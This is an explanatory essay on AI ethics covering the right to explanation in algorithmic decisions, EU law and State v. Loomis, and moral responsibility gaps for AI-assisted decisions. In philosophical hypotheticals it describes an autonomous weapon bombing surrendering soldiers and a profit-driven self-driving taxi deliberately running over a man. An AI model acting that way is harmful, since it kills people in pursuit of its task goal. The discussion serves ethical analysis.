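### Acting on a decision and contesting it

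In 2009, Washington, D.C. introduced IMPACT, a model to identify poorly performing teachers. It was complex and proprietary, and teachers who lost their jobs could find nobody to tell them why. In *The Right to Explanation*, Vredenburgh (2022) uses this and similar cases to argue for a moral right to explanation.

Her argument starts from people's interest in "informed self-advocacy", the ability to represent their interests to decision-makers and pursue them under an institution's rules. People need to be able to comment on proposed rules, plan how to meet existing ones, and have mistakes and unfair treatment put right. Josef K., in Kafka's *The Trial*, can do none of this because nobody tells him the charge or the rules.

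Vredenburgh adopts an account of rights on which an interest grounds a right only if it is weighty, widespread and under threat. The right must also protect the interest better than the alternatives would, without imposing burdens that anyone could reasonably reject. She applies this account to hierarchical institutions that people cannot realistically avoid, including private ones that distribute important goods such as credit. Her argument applies whether or not an institution uses algorithms, since a human bureaucracy can be just as opaque.

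Vredenburgh argues that people need an explanation as well as evidence of unfairness, and gives the case of Kyle Behm, who applied for several low-skill service jobs in 2012 and 2013 and was rejected for all of them. A friend told him that he had scored "red" on a personality test. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint. Most applicants with the same evidence would not have known what to do with it. They would have needed to know why the employers thought the test was relevant to the job, because they would have to contest that claim.

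Vredenburgh asks institutions to state their main rules and the reasons for them, and to give people free access to experts who can help them use this information, as caseworkers do in welfare offices. To keep the burden tolerable, she does not ask for a full account of every decision.

Knowing the general rule behind a decision can be enough for someone to find a mistake in their own case. An Australian government program for detecting welfare overpayments assumed that people earned their income evenly over the year. Suppose a fruit picker earns $26,000 in six months and nothing in the other six. The program would assume she earned $1,000 every fortnight, and might demand repayment of benefits she received while she had no income. If she knows the program averages income this way, she can see the error without an explanation of her own case.

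### Respect and legitimacy

A bank may also owe an explanation to an applicant who can do nothing with it. Even if the refusal is correct and final, telling her why treats her as a person who can assess reasons. *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2019) mentions the related idea that transparency can be a democratic value in itself as well as a means of overturning decisions. Respect might require only a sentence or two of explanation, but it would have to be true. Inventing a convincing reason does not respect the applicant, even if it satisfies her.

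Arguments from legitimacy are about how institutions may use power. Seth Lazar argues that the public must be able to know and challenge how those who govern use their power. Opaque computer systems could make this impossible, according to MINT's *Legitimacy, Authority, Democracy, Explanation, in Oxford Studies in Political Philosophy*, a short notice of his paper. This argument is strongest for courts and government agencies. It also seems to support publishing the rules more than writing to each person affected.

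### Aspirin, lithium and accuracy

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine should not require AI to be explainable, because it does not require explanations elsewhere. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they are still unsure why lithium stabilises mood. They have good evidence that both drugs work, which London thinks matters more than knowing how they work.

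Doctors have also harmed patients by trusting plausible explanations. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed they were wrong. London concludes that hospitals should test an AI system on the exact task it will perform and use it only for that task. If hospitals chose a less accurate system because doctors could follow its reasoning, some patients' diseases would go undiagnosed.

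One of London's examples also supports the other side. A neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than others. The ratings were accurate because hospitals usually sent asthma patients straight to intensive care, but a hospital that used them to decide who needed intensive care would have endangered these patients. London uses the example to argue that a system needs testing for each specific use. But the available records showed only how patients fared with the treatment they got, so a test on those records would have confirmed the low risk. Seeing that the model linked asthma to a lower risk of death gave its developers a reason to suspect a problem before any patient was harmed.

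London's argument is also less convincing for loans than for medicine. A patient mainly wants a treatment that works, and a trial can show whether it does. A loan applicant also wants a fair decision, which an accurate model may not give her. Even the model's accuracy is hard to establish, because the bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. Blackman reviewed the arguments on both sides for medical AI and found a compelling case against opaque systems that act autonomously, but not against all opaque systems.

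Cordasco and Véliz raise a different problem about accuracy. An explanation that helps people advocate for themselves has to be true and open to checking, but for some decisions nobody can list the right criteria in advance. For example, a panel choosing a research director might recognise the best candidate without being able to prove it. If it had to give reasons the other candidates could check, it might instead choose whoever had the most publications. Cordasco and Véliz conclude that self-advocacy alone cannot justify a general right to explanation, although legality, fairness or trust may require a full explanation in some cases.

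In *No right to an explanation*, Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) argue that in most cases there is no such right. They accept that sometimes only an explanation would expose an unjustified decision, but think this happens too rarely to support a right. Rarity alone is a weak objection, because most appeals may fail too, and that would not rule out a right to appeal. A person also often cannot tell whether she has grounds for an appeal until she hears the reasons for the decision. Karlan and Kugelberg's stronger argument is that other measures might protect people better. An audit, for instance, can find errors that no applicant has complained about.

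### Are human decisions any clearer?

Zerilli and colleagues support some right to explanation, but worry that people hold AI to a standard of transparency that human decision-makers do not meet. They quote a researcher who says that a human credit checker is more likely to approve a loan for a well-dressed applicant than for an unshaven one. The checker is unlikely to give appearance as a reason, and may not know that it influenced her. Judges can be just as unaware of what influences them. Zerilli and colleagues cite a review which found that prejudicial publicity affects judges and jurors similarly.

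People can also sincerely give reasons for choices they never made. *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* (Peters, 2022) describes an experiment in which participants chose the more attractive of two faces. The experimenter then secretly swapped the photographs and asked participants to justify their choice. Most did not notice and gave reasons for choosing the face they had rejected.

Zerilli and colleagues think that the reasons people give for their actions are still good enough for most purposes. We can explain that Mary stayed at home on Saturday because she is saving for a house, without describing the state of her neurons. They argue that explanations of algorithmic decisions should be at the same level, so a lender should say which factors counted and how much, but need not describe how its neural network works internally. They think the standard should depend on what is at stake,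 regardless of whether a person or a machine decides. But they would accept a stricter standard for AI if it could become much more accurate and less discriminatory than people.

One reply is that people can be questioned. An applicant can ask a loan officer whether she would have refused someone else with the same debts, and her answer commits her in similar cases. Peters argues that people who give reasons often go on to think and act in line with them. Suppose the officer says she refused an applicant because his debts exceed 40% of his income. Even if this was only an excuse, she now has some reason to refuse the next well-dressed applicant with similar debts. A program that explains a model's output afterwards does not constrain the model's later outputs in this way. Language models can answer questions too, but their answers may not constrain what they do either, as in the swerving-car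 example from Mayne and colleagues.

Peters claims only that this sometimes makes human decisions more transparent. He does not show how often loan officers stick to the reasons they give. A bank could also make its software consistent by using a rule that people can read. Peters mentions Maclure's reply that institutions surround human decision-makers with norms and checks that can make up for their individual failings. An institution could put its AI under similar checks, but it would have to set them up.

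Hill argues in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics* that the hidden processes behind human decisions are fairly stable and similar from person to person, while those of AI systems are diverse and change quickly. Banks know roughly which prejudices to look for in a loan officer, but a model could discriminate through a combination of features that nobody has thought to check. This is a good reason to examine models more closely than people, but an explanation given to one applicant may not reveal a pattern that appears only across thousands of applications.

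### One refused loan

Suppose a bank's software scores each loan applicant, and loan officers normally approve anyone who scores at least 60. An applicant scores 55, and an officer refuses her the loan.

| Factor | Her points | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 30 |
| Record of past payments | 25 | 30 |
| Existing debt | 5 | 25 |
| Time at current address | 5 | 15 |

The officer could explain that she refused the loan mainly because the applicant owes £10,000, and people with that much debt more often fail to repay. The applicant might then realise that £4,000 of this debt belongs to someone else with the same name. She could also argue that £10,000 is not too much for someone with her income.

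The bank could instead explain the system's logic, including the four factors, the maximum points for each, and the rule that every £500 of debt deducts one point. The applicant could then object that points for time at an address are unfair to nurses who move between short contracts. But she would not discover the false £4,000, because this explanation covers only the rules for all applicants and leaves out the information the bank holds about her.

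If the bank told her how to get a different result, it might say that paying off £2,500 of debt would bring her to 60 points. This is true, but she could spend that money needlessly, because she would already have had 63 points without the false £4,000.

Advice about how to get a different result also has to be practical. Researchers call a person's ability to reverse an unfavourable decision "recourse". Ji (2026) notes in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* that later work on recourse calls for steps people can actually take. Vredenburgh would have the bank tell applicants its rules and what generally causes people to repay. An applicant who cares only about points might stay in a flat she wants to leave, raising her score without making her better able to repay.

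Muralidharan and Savulescu argue that people who want to plan or contest a decision need to understand why the decision is correct more than how an algorithm reached it. This fits the applicant's situation well if she also sees the facts the bank relied on. But a bank could defend a refusal with a good reason when its model had used a bad one, such as a stand-in for race. Someone therefore needs access to the system's logic, though an auditor or a free expert of the kind Vredenburgh proposes could probably use it better than the applicant could.

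### The right to explanation in EU law

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. Where the GDPR allows such a decision because of a contract or the person's consent, the person can ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Only Recital 71, which is not binding, mentions an explanation of the decision reached. *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* describes the existence of a legal right to an explanation as controversial.

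A lender might try to avoid these rules by having an officer sign every refusal. The Court of Justice of the EU made this harder in December 2023 with its ruling in *SCHUFA* (C-634/21). A lender had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied negative information about them. SCHUFA told the applicant their score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret, arguing that the lender had made the decision. The Court ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. Otherwise the agency could deny having decided anything, and the lender would not know enough to explain the score.

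How much the officer relies on the score is therefore a legal question. If she refuses 98 of every 100 applicants who score below 60, the score probably counts as the decision, but this is much less clear if she refuses only 55. The Court set no figure, and even a high rate of agreement could mean that she examined each case and usually reached the same conclusion.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment found her insufficiently creditworthy. The Court held that Article 15 gives a person in her position a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The Court suggested that it could be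 enough to say how far different personal data would have changed the result. A company that claims a trade secret must give the disputed information to a court or data protection authority, which then decides how much the person may see.

The Court asks for the principles "actually applied", so a plausible account that misdescribes the system would not be enough. In the loan example, the bank might comply by explaining how a lower debt would have changed the score. If the bank did not mention the £10,000, the applicant could find the mistake by using her separate right to a copy of her data.

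Article 86 of the AI Act covers more AI-assisted decisions because it does not require the decision to be fully automated. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk systems, including those that assess creditworthiness. The decision must significantly affect a person in a way that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, unless other EU law already gives her this right.

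Article 86 covers most of the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as lending, hiring and policing. A CT tool is usually high-risk because it is a medical device rather than because of Annex III, so patients would generally have no right to an explanation under this article.

Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date is for Annex III systems. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, so its date may not have formally changed, but it depends on the postponed rules for classifying systems as high-risk. Loan applicants probably cannot count on it before 2 December 2027.

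### State v. Loomis

In 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court took a different approach to a score that the defendant could not examine. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to two charges after police linked him to a drive-by shooting. COMPAS rated him a high risk, and the judge referred to that rating when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that this violated due process because the developer treated COMPAS's weighting of factors as a trade secret, so he could not challenge the rating's accuracy.

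The court upheld the sentence. It noted that Loomis could check his answers to the COMPAS questionnaire and the public records behind the rating. A defendant could catch the typing errors that Rudin worries about this way, but not a badly chosen weight. The court did not require the developer to disclose the weights, but it limited how judges may use the tool. A COMPAS rating may not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and judges must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Reports containing a rating must also warn judges about its limits, including that it relies on group data and that some studies had questioned whether it disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk.

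Under *SCHUFA*, the more a lender relies on a score, the stronger the applicant's claim to an explanation. The Wisconsin court tried to make an explanation less necessary by limiting how much judges could rely on a defendant's rating. That limit protects defendants only if judges who have seen a rating can keep it from influencing them too much, and research on prejudicial publicity gives some reason to doubt that they can.

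## Who is morally responsible for an AI-assisted decision?

A patient who learns why her doctor did not send her for tests may still want to know who is responsible for that decision. If the doctor was following advice from software, several people contributed to the decision. Philosophers disagree about which of them we can fairly blame, and about whether we should be looking for someone to blame.

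### Control, knowledge and three kinds of responsibility

Most accounts of moral responsibility hold that a person is responsible for what she did only if she had enough control over it and knew enough about what she was doing. Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby (2023), in *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI*, add that a lack of control or knowledge excuses her only if it was not her own fault. For example, a doctor who never opened a patient's file is not excused by not knowing what was in it.

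"Who is responsible?" can mean at least three things. *Owning Decisions* (Zeiser, 2024) separates them, drawing on work by Gary Watson and David Shoemaker. Accountability concerns whom others may blame or punish. The control and knowledge conditions matter most here, because it would be unfair to blame someone who did not meet them. Answerability concerns who can explain and justify the decision. Attributability concerns whose decision it was, meaning whose values and character it expresses, as a lenient sentence expresses a judge's leniency.

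The person whose values a decision expresses is often also answerable and accountable for it, but not always. A manager may take the blame for her employee's decision. A doctor who relied on opaque software may be unable to justify the result but still deserve blame for carelessness.

### The argument for a responsibility gap

Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), argued that machines that learn can cause harm for which nobody is responsible. His argument has four steps:

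1. We can justly hold someone responsible for an outcome only if she knew the relevant facts and could freely choose between alternatives.
2. With an ordinary machine, somebody meets this condition. The manual tells the operator what the machine will do, which gives her control over it and makes her responsible for the results. If the machine does something else, the manufacturer is responsible.
3. A learning machine can change its own rules while in use, so neither the operator nor the manufacturer can predict or control everything it does.
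4. For some of the harm that such machines cause, there is therefore nobody whom we can justly hold responsible.

If someone burns down his house with a candle, he is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. Matthias contrasts this with a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day strands an executive for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer can reply that the lift had adjusted its own settings since the sale. Matthias thought it unrealistic to give up learning machines, so society is left with this gap in responsibility.

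*Responsibility Gaps* defines a gap as a mismatch between the responsibility that leading theories allow us to assign and the amount that, intuitively, someone ought to bear. An accident for which nobody is responsible is therefore not necessarily a gap. Matthias mentions a technician who steers a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with a long radio delay, and loses it in a hole. Nobody is responsible for the loss, but there is no gap because nobody needs to be. There may be several kinds of gap, since there are several kinds of responsibility, and Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) distinguish four.

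*Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007) describes an autonomous weapon that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their arms, perhaps because it has calculated that guarding prisoners would be too burdensome. Someone clearly ought to be responsible, since a human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime. Sparrow finds no suitable candidate among the programmers, the commanding officer and the machine. The more autonomous the weapon is, the less its choice of target belongs to the people who built it or sent it out, and he doubts that anyone could hold a machine responsible. He also argues that a just war requires someone to be responsible for each death, because we owe our enemies at least that much respect and their families are entitled to know who killed them and why. He concludes that using such weapons would be wrong.

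### When a person makes the final decision

Neither argument applies directly to a doctor with advice on her screen. Many decision aids stop learning before they go into use, and she can reject what they recommend. Matthias discusses software that looks for lung cancer cells in biopsy images, and he calls it a "trivial solution" to have an expert verify each diagnosis and take responsibility for it. This solution fails in his example only because the software is meant for places that have no expert. Sparrow also accepts that requiring human approval for each attack would avoid his problem for a while. He doubts that armies will keep the requirement, because the military advantages that lead them to build autonomous weapons are also reasons to remove a person who slows the weapons down.

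Babushkina, in *AI, Decisions, and the Reasons to Believe*, argues that using AI to make a decision does not exempt a person from responsibility. Unlike someone forced to act at gunpoint, the user remains free and can look for further information. The user may even be to blame for letting their own judgement deteriorate.

This reply deals with control better than with knowledge. Smith, Birchley and Ives point out in *Artificial intelligence in clinical decision-making* (2024) that hospitals use these systems because they can process more data than any clinician could. This makes it unclear how a clinician could recognise a system's errors. If she overrules advice that looks wrong to her, she may be the one who is wrong. An explanation might give her the knowledge she needs, as Baum and colleagues hope, but only if it lets her tell whether the advice is sound.

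Lang and colleagues describe a radiologist who thinks a patient's tumour may be malignant. An AI system, which has a better record than he does, reports with high confidence that the tumour is benign. He has disagreed with the system several times before and been wrong, so he defers to it and does not recommend a biopsy. The tumour is malignant, and the patient dies. Without the system, he would have kept to his own opinion.

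The radiologist controlled the decision, but he did not know that the advice was wrong, and given the system's record it is hard to call his ignorance careless. Lang and colleagues think that cases like this produce responsibility gaps. But a doctor who trusts a reliable blood test that gives a false result is also blameless, and few people would say that somebody ought to bear responsibility for that. If the radiologist's case is different, someone must be answerable for something in it besides the bad luck of an unusual tumour.

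### Whose value judgement was it?

Zeiser thinks the missing element is ownership of the decision. An attributability gap arises when a tool's advice presupposes values that strongly influence the decision but the decision-maker has not endorsed them. He imagines a recruiter, Susan, who wants a diverse workforce, sometimes puts specialist skills first, and is wary of workaholics. If she reads all the applications herself, her choice expresses these values. If she follows a ranking without knowing how the software weighs experience against education, the choice is less hers, even if the ranking contains no factual errors.

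A medical example shows how this can happen when everyone agrees on the facts. Suppose a system estimates each patient's risk of cancer and advises whether to refer her for tests. Its settings treat a missed cancer as *k* times as bad as a false alarm. For a patient with risk *p*, the expected loss from not referring her is *p* × *k*, and the expected loss from referring her is 1 − *p*. Referral is better when

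*p* × *k* > 1 − *p*, which means *p* > 1 / (*k* + 1)

With *k* = 10, the system recommends referral above a risk of 1/11, or about 9%. The doctor thinks a missed cancer is 30 times as bad as a false alarm, so she would refer above 1/31, or about 3%. A patient has a risk of 5%, so the screen shows "no referral". The table gives the consequences for 100 patients with this risk, five of whom have cancer.

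| | Refer all 100 | Refer none |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | 95 false alarms | 5 missed cancers |
| Loss if a missed cancer counts 10 times | 95 | 50 |
| Loss if a missed cancer counts 30 times | 95 | 150 |

If the doctor sees only "no referral" and accepts it, she has formally made the decision. But the decision depended on the judgement that a missed cancer is only ten times as bad as a false alarm. Whoever chose that ratio made the judgement, and the doctor would reject it if she knew about it. If the patient turns out to have cancer, an investigation that looks for a malfunction will find none, because the risk really was 5% and the system applied its settings correctly.

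Sometimes it may be impossible to find anyone who made the judgement. If engineers leave the cut-off at a default of 50%, the system treats a missed cancer and a false alarm as equally bad, which probably nobody involved believes. Other systems learn from past decisions. *Diffused responsibility* (Bleher and Braun, 2022) discusses a "digital tumor board" for breast cancer that calculates how likely doctors would be to choose each treatment and presents the results as recommendation scores. Suppose a referral tool worked in the same way, and half of the past doctors had treated a missed cancer as 10 times as bad as a false alarm and half as 30 times as bad. A patient with a 5% risk would get a score of about 50% for referral, because only the second group would refer them, and that score would not represent either group's view.

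Even careful designers make such judgements. Matthias says the programmer of the lung cancer software "correctly" chose to risk more false alarms in order to miss fewer cancers. Most people would agree that missing fewer cancers is worth some extra false alarms. How many is more debatable, since, as Matthias notes, a false diagnosis can cause great financial and emotional harm.

Zeiser considers three ways to make the decision the doctor's own. One is for the developer to tell her that the ratio is ten, so that she can choose whether to endorse it. If she already favoured ten but did not know that the system used it, the match would be accidental, and Zeiser would not count the decision as her own.

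She could also set the ratio herself. At 30, the advice for this patient changes to "refer". Zeiser prefers that users state or select their values. If software inferred her ratio from her earlier referrals, she might not know what the ratio was, and so could not endorse it.

The system could instead show only the 5% risk and let the doctor decide whether to refer the patient. This removes the most obvious value judgement, but Zeiser argues that descriptions contain value judgements too. Developers decide which patients to include in the data and what to count as the disease. If they count only cancers that are likely to become dangerous, this patient's risk might be 3% rather than 5%, just below the doctor's referral threshold of 3.2%, so she would not refer. The developers' view of which cancers matter would then have changed her decision, even though the system recommended nothing.

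The gap is limited in practice because the two ratios lead to different advice only for patients with risks between about 3.2% and 9.1%. Doctors also adopted other people's values long before AI, for example by following national guidelines that contain a threshold. Zeiser accepts that this is unavoidable and that ownership comes in degrees. He suspects that machine learning makes the problem worse because developers make many of these choices by intuition and do not always follow a formal method. If he is right, a tool whose developers publish its ratio and their reasons for it need not be worse than a guideline in this respect.

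It may not always be desirable for the individual doctor to own the judgement either. If every doctor set her own ratio, this patient's referral would depend on who was on duty. A hospital might prefer to set one ratio for everybody. The judgement would then be the hospital's, though its doctors could still endorse it or object. The patient has a claim too, since she would live with the missed cancer or the needless tests. Rosalind McDougall has argued that medical AI should adjust to patients' values. Zeiser focuses on the decision-maker's values and leaves open which decisions need this kind of ownership.

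### Is there a gap, and would it matter?

Lang and colleagues describe two ways of denying that AI creates responsibility gaps. One is to say that nobody did anything wrong. If a tool has passed proper tests and doctors widely accept it as the standard of care, relying on it is not wrong, even when it leads to harm. Buyers of factory goods similarly accept a small share of defective items. On this view, the radiologist's patient suffered a misfortune. The argument works less well for the patient with a 5% risk, because accuracy tests cannot show that ten is the right ratio.

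The other way is to trace the harm back to a person. Ezio Di Nucci argues that whoever delegates a task to a machine keeps the responsibility for it. If a hospital uses software to run a lottery for a scarce treatment, its staff are as responsible for the result as if they had picked the patients by throwing darts. His argument is convincing for the lottery because the staff understand exactly what they have delegated. But a doctor who does not know about the ratio of ten has delegated a value judgement without realising it, so she is responsible for it only if she should have asked.

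Johannes Himmelreich rejects the claim that commanders lack control over whether an autonomous weapon inflicts harm, and argues that superiors can be responsible because they are in command. The same reasoning would make hospital managers responsible for the tools they introduce, even if they never see a patient.

Daniel Tigard argues that technology does not create a responsibility gap, because our practices of holding people responsible are already varied enough to cover such cases. Bleher and Braun report his comparison with pets, whose owners are responsible for damage they could neither foresee nor directly control. Someone who believes in the gap could answer that making an owner pay for a broken fence is different from blaming him for it. Tigard's argument is more convincing if we care about several kinds of responsibility than if we care only about blame.

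Peter Königs asks those who worry about responsibility gaps to say more precisely when the gaps occur and why they are bad. He thinks neither their likely consequences nor the requirements of a just war show that we should be concerned. Some of the practical worries can be addressed. For instance, a compensation fund could pay an injured patient without anyone deciding whom to blame.

John Danaher goes further and argues that some responsibility gaps are welcome. Some moral choices are tragic because every option sacrifices something important, and responsibility for them is a heavy burden. A doctor with one intensive care bed and two patients who need it faces such a choice. Delegating the choice to a machine could spare her the burden, if we accept that nobody is fully responsible for the outcome. Lauritz Munch and colleagues think there is a reason to welcome gaps even when no choice is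 tragic and nobody feels distress. Being responsible for wrongdoing can be bad for a person, so automating a decision can spare someone that harm.

Both arguments are stronger for automated decisions than for AI-assisted ones. A doctor who has the final say about the bed still has to choose, and the advice may only give her something else to regret. The benefits also don't go to the patient who did not get the bed, whose family may want someone to answer for the decision. Lang and colleagues side with Christian List, who thinks we should tolerate new AI technologies only if we can fill the responsibility gaps they create. They contrast this with Simpson and Müller's argument, made in a military context, that large enough benefits can justify a gap.

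### Answerability without fault

Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility* (2024) that AI produces an abundance of responsibility, in the sense of answerability rather than blameworthiness. On his account, a person is answerable for a harm if she caused it and had an obligation beforehand to guard against it, even if she did nothing wrong.

Kiener's main example comes from Bernard Williams. A lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. According to Shoemaker, the driver is not answerable, because the accident does not reflect his judgement. Kiener thinks he is answerable, because everyone who drives has an obligation to guard against accidents. The child's parents may ask him what happened, and he owes them an answer. He can answer briefly, for example by saying that he did his best and that the accident was beyond his control.

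To support this, Kiener uses John Gardner's idea that a reason to do something does not disappear when we fail to do it. A parent who had good reason to take the children to the beach today, but didn't, now has reason to do the next best thing, such as going tomorrow or at least apologising. The driver took every reasonable precaution, but the accident he was trying to prevent still happened. If he dismissed it as bad luck that had nothing to do with him, he would disrespect the family and hurt them further. Kiener argues that a duty to answer best explains what the driver should do instead, but does not claim this is conclusive proof.

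Kiener then replaces the driver with an AI system. Software engineers, testers, compliance officers, interface designers and users all contributed to what the lorry does and had obligations to prevent accidents. Many of them may therefore be answerable, and the difficulty is deciding how to deal with so many people.

Under strict answerability, the patient in the referral case would get more than one answer. The doctor could explain why she relied on the tool, the developer could explain why the tool counts a missed cancer ten times as much as a false alarm, and the hospital could explain why it bought a tool that does not show this number. Questioning only the doctor would leave out the most important part of the explanation.

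It is less clear that every contributor caused the harm. A tester who checked an unrelated part of the software probably did not, so Kiener's account needs some way to exclude such contributors. People who believe in a gap may also be looking for someone to blame. Everyone who is answerable in Kiener's sense could be blameless, which would leave a gap in accountability even if many people were answerable.

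*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to AI agents, which carry out many steps without asking for approval. In the paper's example, an agent handles dozens of messages an hour for a research leader. If she approved each reply, she would lose the benefit of the agent. The paper proposes that she decide in advance on rules, values and the conditions under which the agent should refer a matter to her, then inspect the results and revise the rules. She is answerable for harm that the agent causes because she had the opportunity to take precautions. A doctor who sets a ratio of 30 before seeing any patients exercises a simple form of this control.

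### Proposals for sharing responsibility

By default, the clinician is responsible because she makes the final decision. Smith and colleagues think this is unjust. They quote an IBM consultant who said that Watson for Oncology, a system that ranked cancer treatments, made recommendations but did not decide what a doctor should do. If a patient is harmed, the doctor is then responsible whether she followed the advice or rejected it, and she becomes a "moral crumple zone" that protects the developer from blame.

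Smith and colleagues mainly object that developers sell these systems as able to do what doctors cannot, and then depend on doctors to catch the errors. Developers who bear no responsibility also have little incentive to make a system safer than profit requires. Smith and colleagues argue that it matters who is responsible even if the patient receives compensation, which a doctor's employer will usually pay, because a lawsuit can still damage the doctor's career and personal life. They admit that their argument would be weaker if doctors could understand the systems, but they expect growing complexity to prevent this.

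They conclude that clinicians and developers should share moral responsibility, divided mainly by what each could foresee. The argument about incentives may justify making developers pay, but it does not by itself show that they were morally responsible for a particular misdiagnosis. Foreseeability gives a better reason to hold each party responsible, because a developer may know from testing that its tool often misses small tumours, and the doctor may know that this patient's symptoms are unusual.

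Lang and colleagues instead accept that nobody may be to blame, and ask clinicians, hospitals, programmers and their companies to take on some responsibility voluntarily. They borrow the term "forced supererogation" from Shlomo Cohen for a situation in which a person must either do more than duty requires or do something wrong, though without being blameworthy for it. For example, the radiologist might acknowledge his part to the family, and the developer might help find out why the system failed. Because several parties take part, nobody has to bear the whole burden. But a party can decline, and others have limited grounds for insisting, since by assumption it is not to blame for the death.

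Trystan Goetze proposes that computing professionals take vicarious responsibility for their systems. Parents often take responsibility for what their child has done, even when the parents are not at fault, because their lives and identities are bound up with the child's. He thinks developers have a similar connection to what they create. Unlike Smith and colleagues' proposal, his does not require that anyone could have foreseen the harm. But an engineer who worked for two months on one component of a large system may not feel, or have, much of a connection to its results.

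In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens suggest "blank check" responsibility, in which a person of sufficiently high standing accepts responsibility for whatever a military robot does. A hospital's medical director could make the same commitment for a diagnostic tool. Patients would then know whom to hold responsible, but Zeiser notes that this provides responsibility without attributability. The director would take the blame for the patient with a 5% risk, even though she never judged that a missed cancer was ten times as bad as a false alarm.

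Sharing responsibility can also weaken it. Bleher and Braun compare this to the bystander effect, in which people fail to help because each assumes that it is not up to them. They think gaps in responsibility come from managing this diffusion badly and are not inevitable when people use AI. A hospital could reduce the risk by dividing the work before it introduces a tool. The developer might be responsible for the accuracy of the risk estimates, a hospital committee for the ratio, and the doctor for noticing facts about the patient that the tool does not have. If a cancer is missed, the family then has a better idea of whom to ask about each part of the decision.

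### Can the system itself be responsible?

Most authors do not hold the AI system itself responsible. Current systems do not seem to understand what they are doing in the way the knowledge condition requires, and they may not be committed to the reasons they produce. Sparrow also thinks that holding someone responsible involves being able to punish them, and it is hard to see how anyone could punish a machine that cannot suffer. He expects that even very advanced machines would be too independent for their makers to be responsible for what they do, but would have too little moral agency to be responsible themselves.

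Altehenger, Menges and Schulte (2024), in *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy*, disagree, but only about attributability. They compare Travis, a human taxi driver who cares only about profit, with Tesber, a self-driving taxi whose goal is to maximise profit. Travis sees a man lying in his way on a dark, narrow road and drives over him, because stopping would delay him and nobody is watching. Tesber does the same in the same situation. We blame Travis because his act shows that he does not care about killing someone, and Altehenger and colleagues argue that the same is true of Tesber.

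The argument depends on what it means to care. Altehenger and colleagues follow Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder, who hold that to care about something is to desire it for its own sake, and that an agent is blameworthy if its behaviour is explained by the lack of a desire for what is right or good. On one theory, an agent desires an outcome in this way if its learning system is in a state where representing the outcome makes a positive learning signal more likely. Many AI systems learn from rewards like this, so Tesber can desire profit. It has no desire to avoid killing people, but its designers could have given it one, and it would then have stopped. Altehenger and colleagues think this possibility distinguishes Tesber from a toddler or a dog, whose biology prevents them from having such a desire.

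Someone who thinks caring requires emotions or moral judgement will reject the argument's first step. Altehenger and colleagues do not claim AI systems have either. They acknowledge that their account of blameworthiness is controversial. They also acknowledge that it remains an open question whether AI can have desires on theories that tie desire to feelings.

Altehenger and colleagues' argument also applies to some decision aids better than others. Developers train many diagnostic tools on labelled images, without the kind of reward learning that Tesber has. Language models are better candidates because developers commonly use rewards to train them. But even if a model were blameworthy in this sense, Altehenger and colleagues say this would not mean that it deserved punishment or owed anyone an explanation. Blaming it could still express protest or start a discussion about its conduct.

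Other dissenters rely on different kinds of responsibility. According to Altehenger and colleagues, List and Migle Laukyte compare artificial agents with groups, and Tigard argues that AI systems can be blameworthy in the answerability sense. Luciano Floridi assigns responsibility without fault to every human or artificial agent in a network. None of these views requires excusing the people involved. Tesber's indifference to the man in the road may explain why it did not stop, but the company could have given it a goal other than profit.

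## How do observers, laws and courts divide responsibility?

After an accident, investigators, newspapers, juries and judges have to decide who is responsible, even if philosophers disagree about how. They often blame the person closest to the machine.

### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when an automated system fails, its operator may take the blame for an outcome they had little control over. She compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the operator protects the technology and the company behind it.

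In March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to *Drivers Are Blamed More Than Their Automated Cars When Both Make Mistakes* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2020), the car's software detected the need to brake a few seconds before the crash but did not brake, and the back-up driver braked too late. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone. It also criticised Uber for assessing risks badly, supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little to prevent complacency. Uber had switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own software was driving, and had cut the crew from two people to one.

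Prosecutors did not charge Uber. They charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment and received three years' probation.

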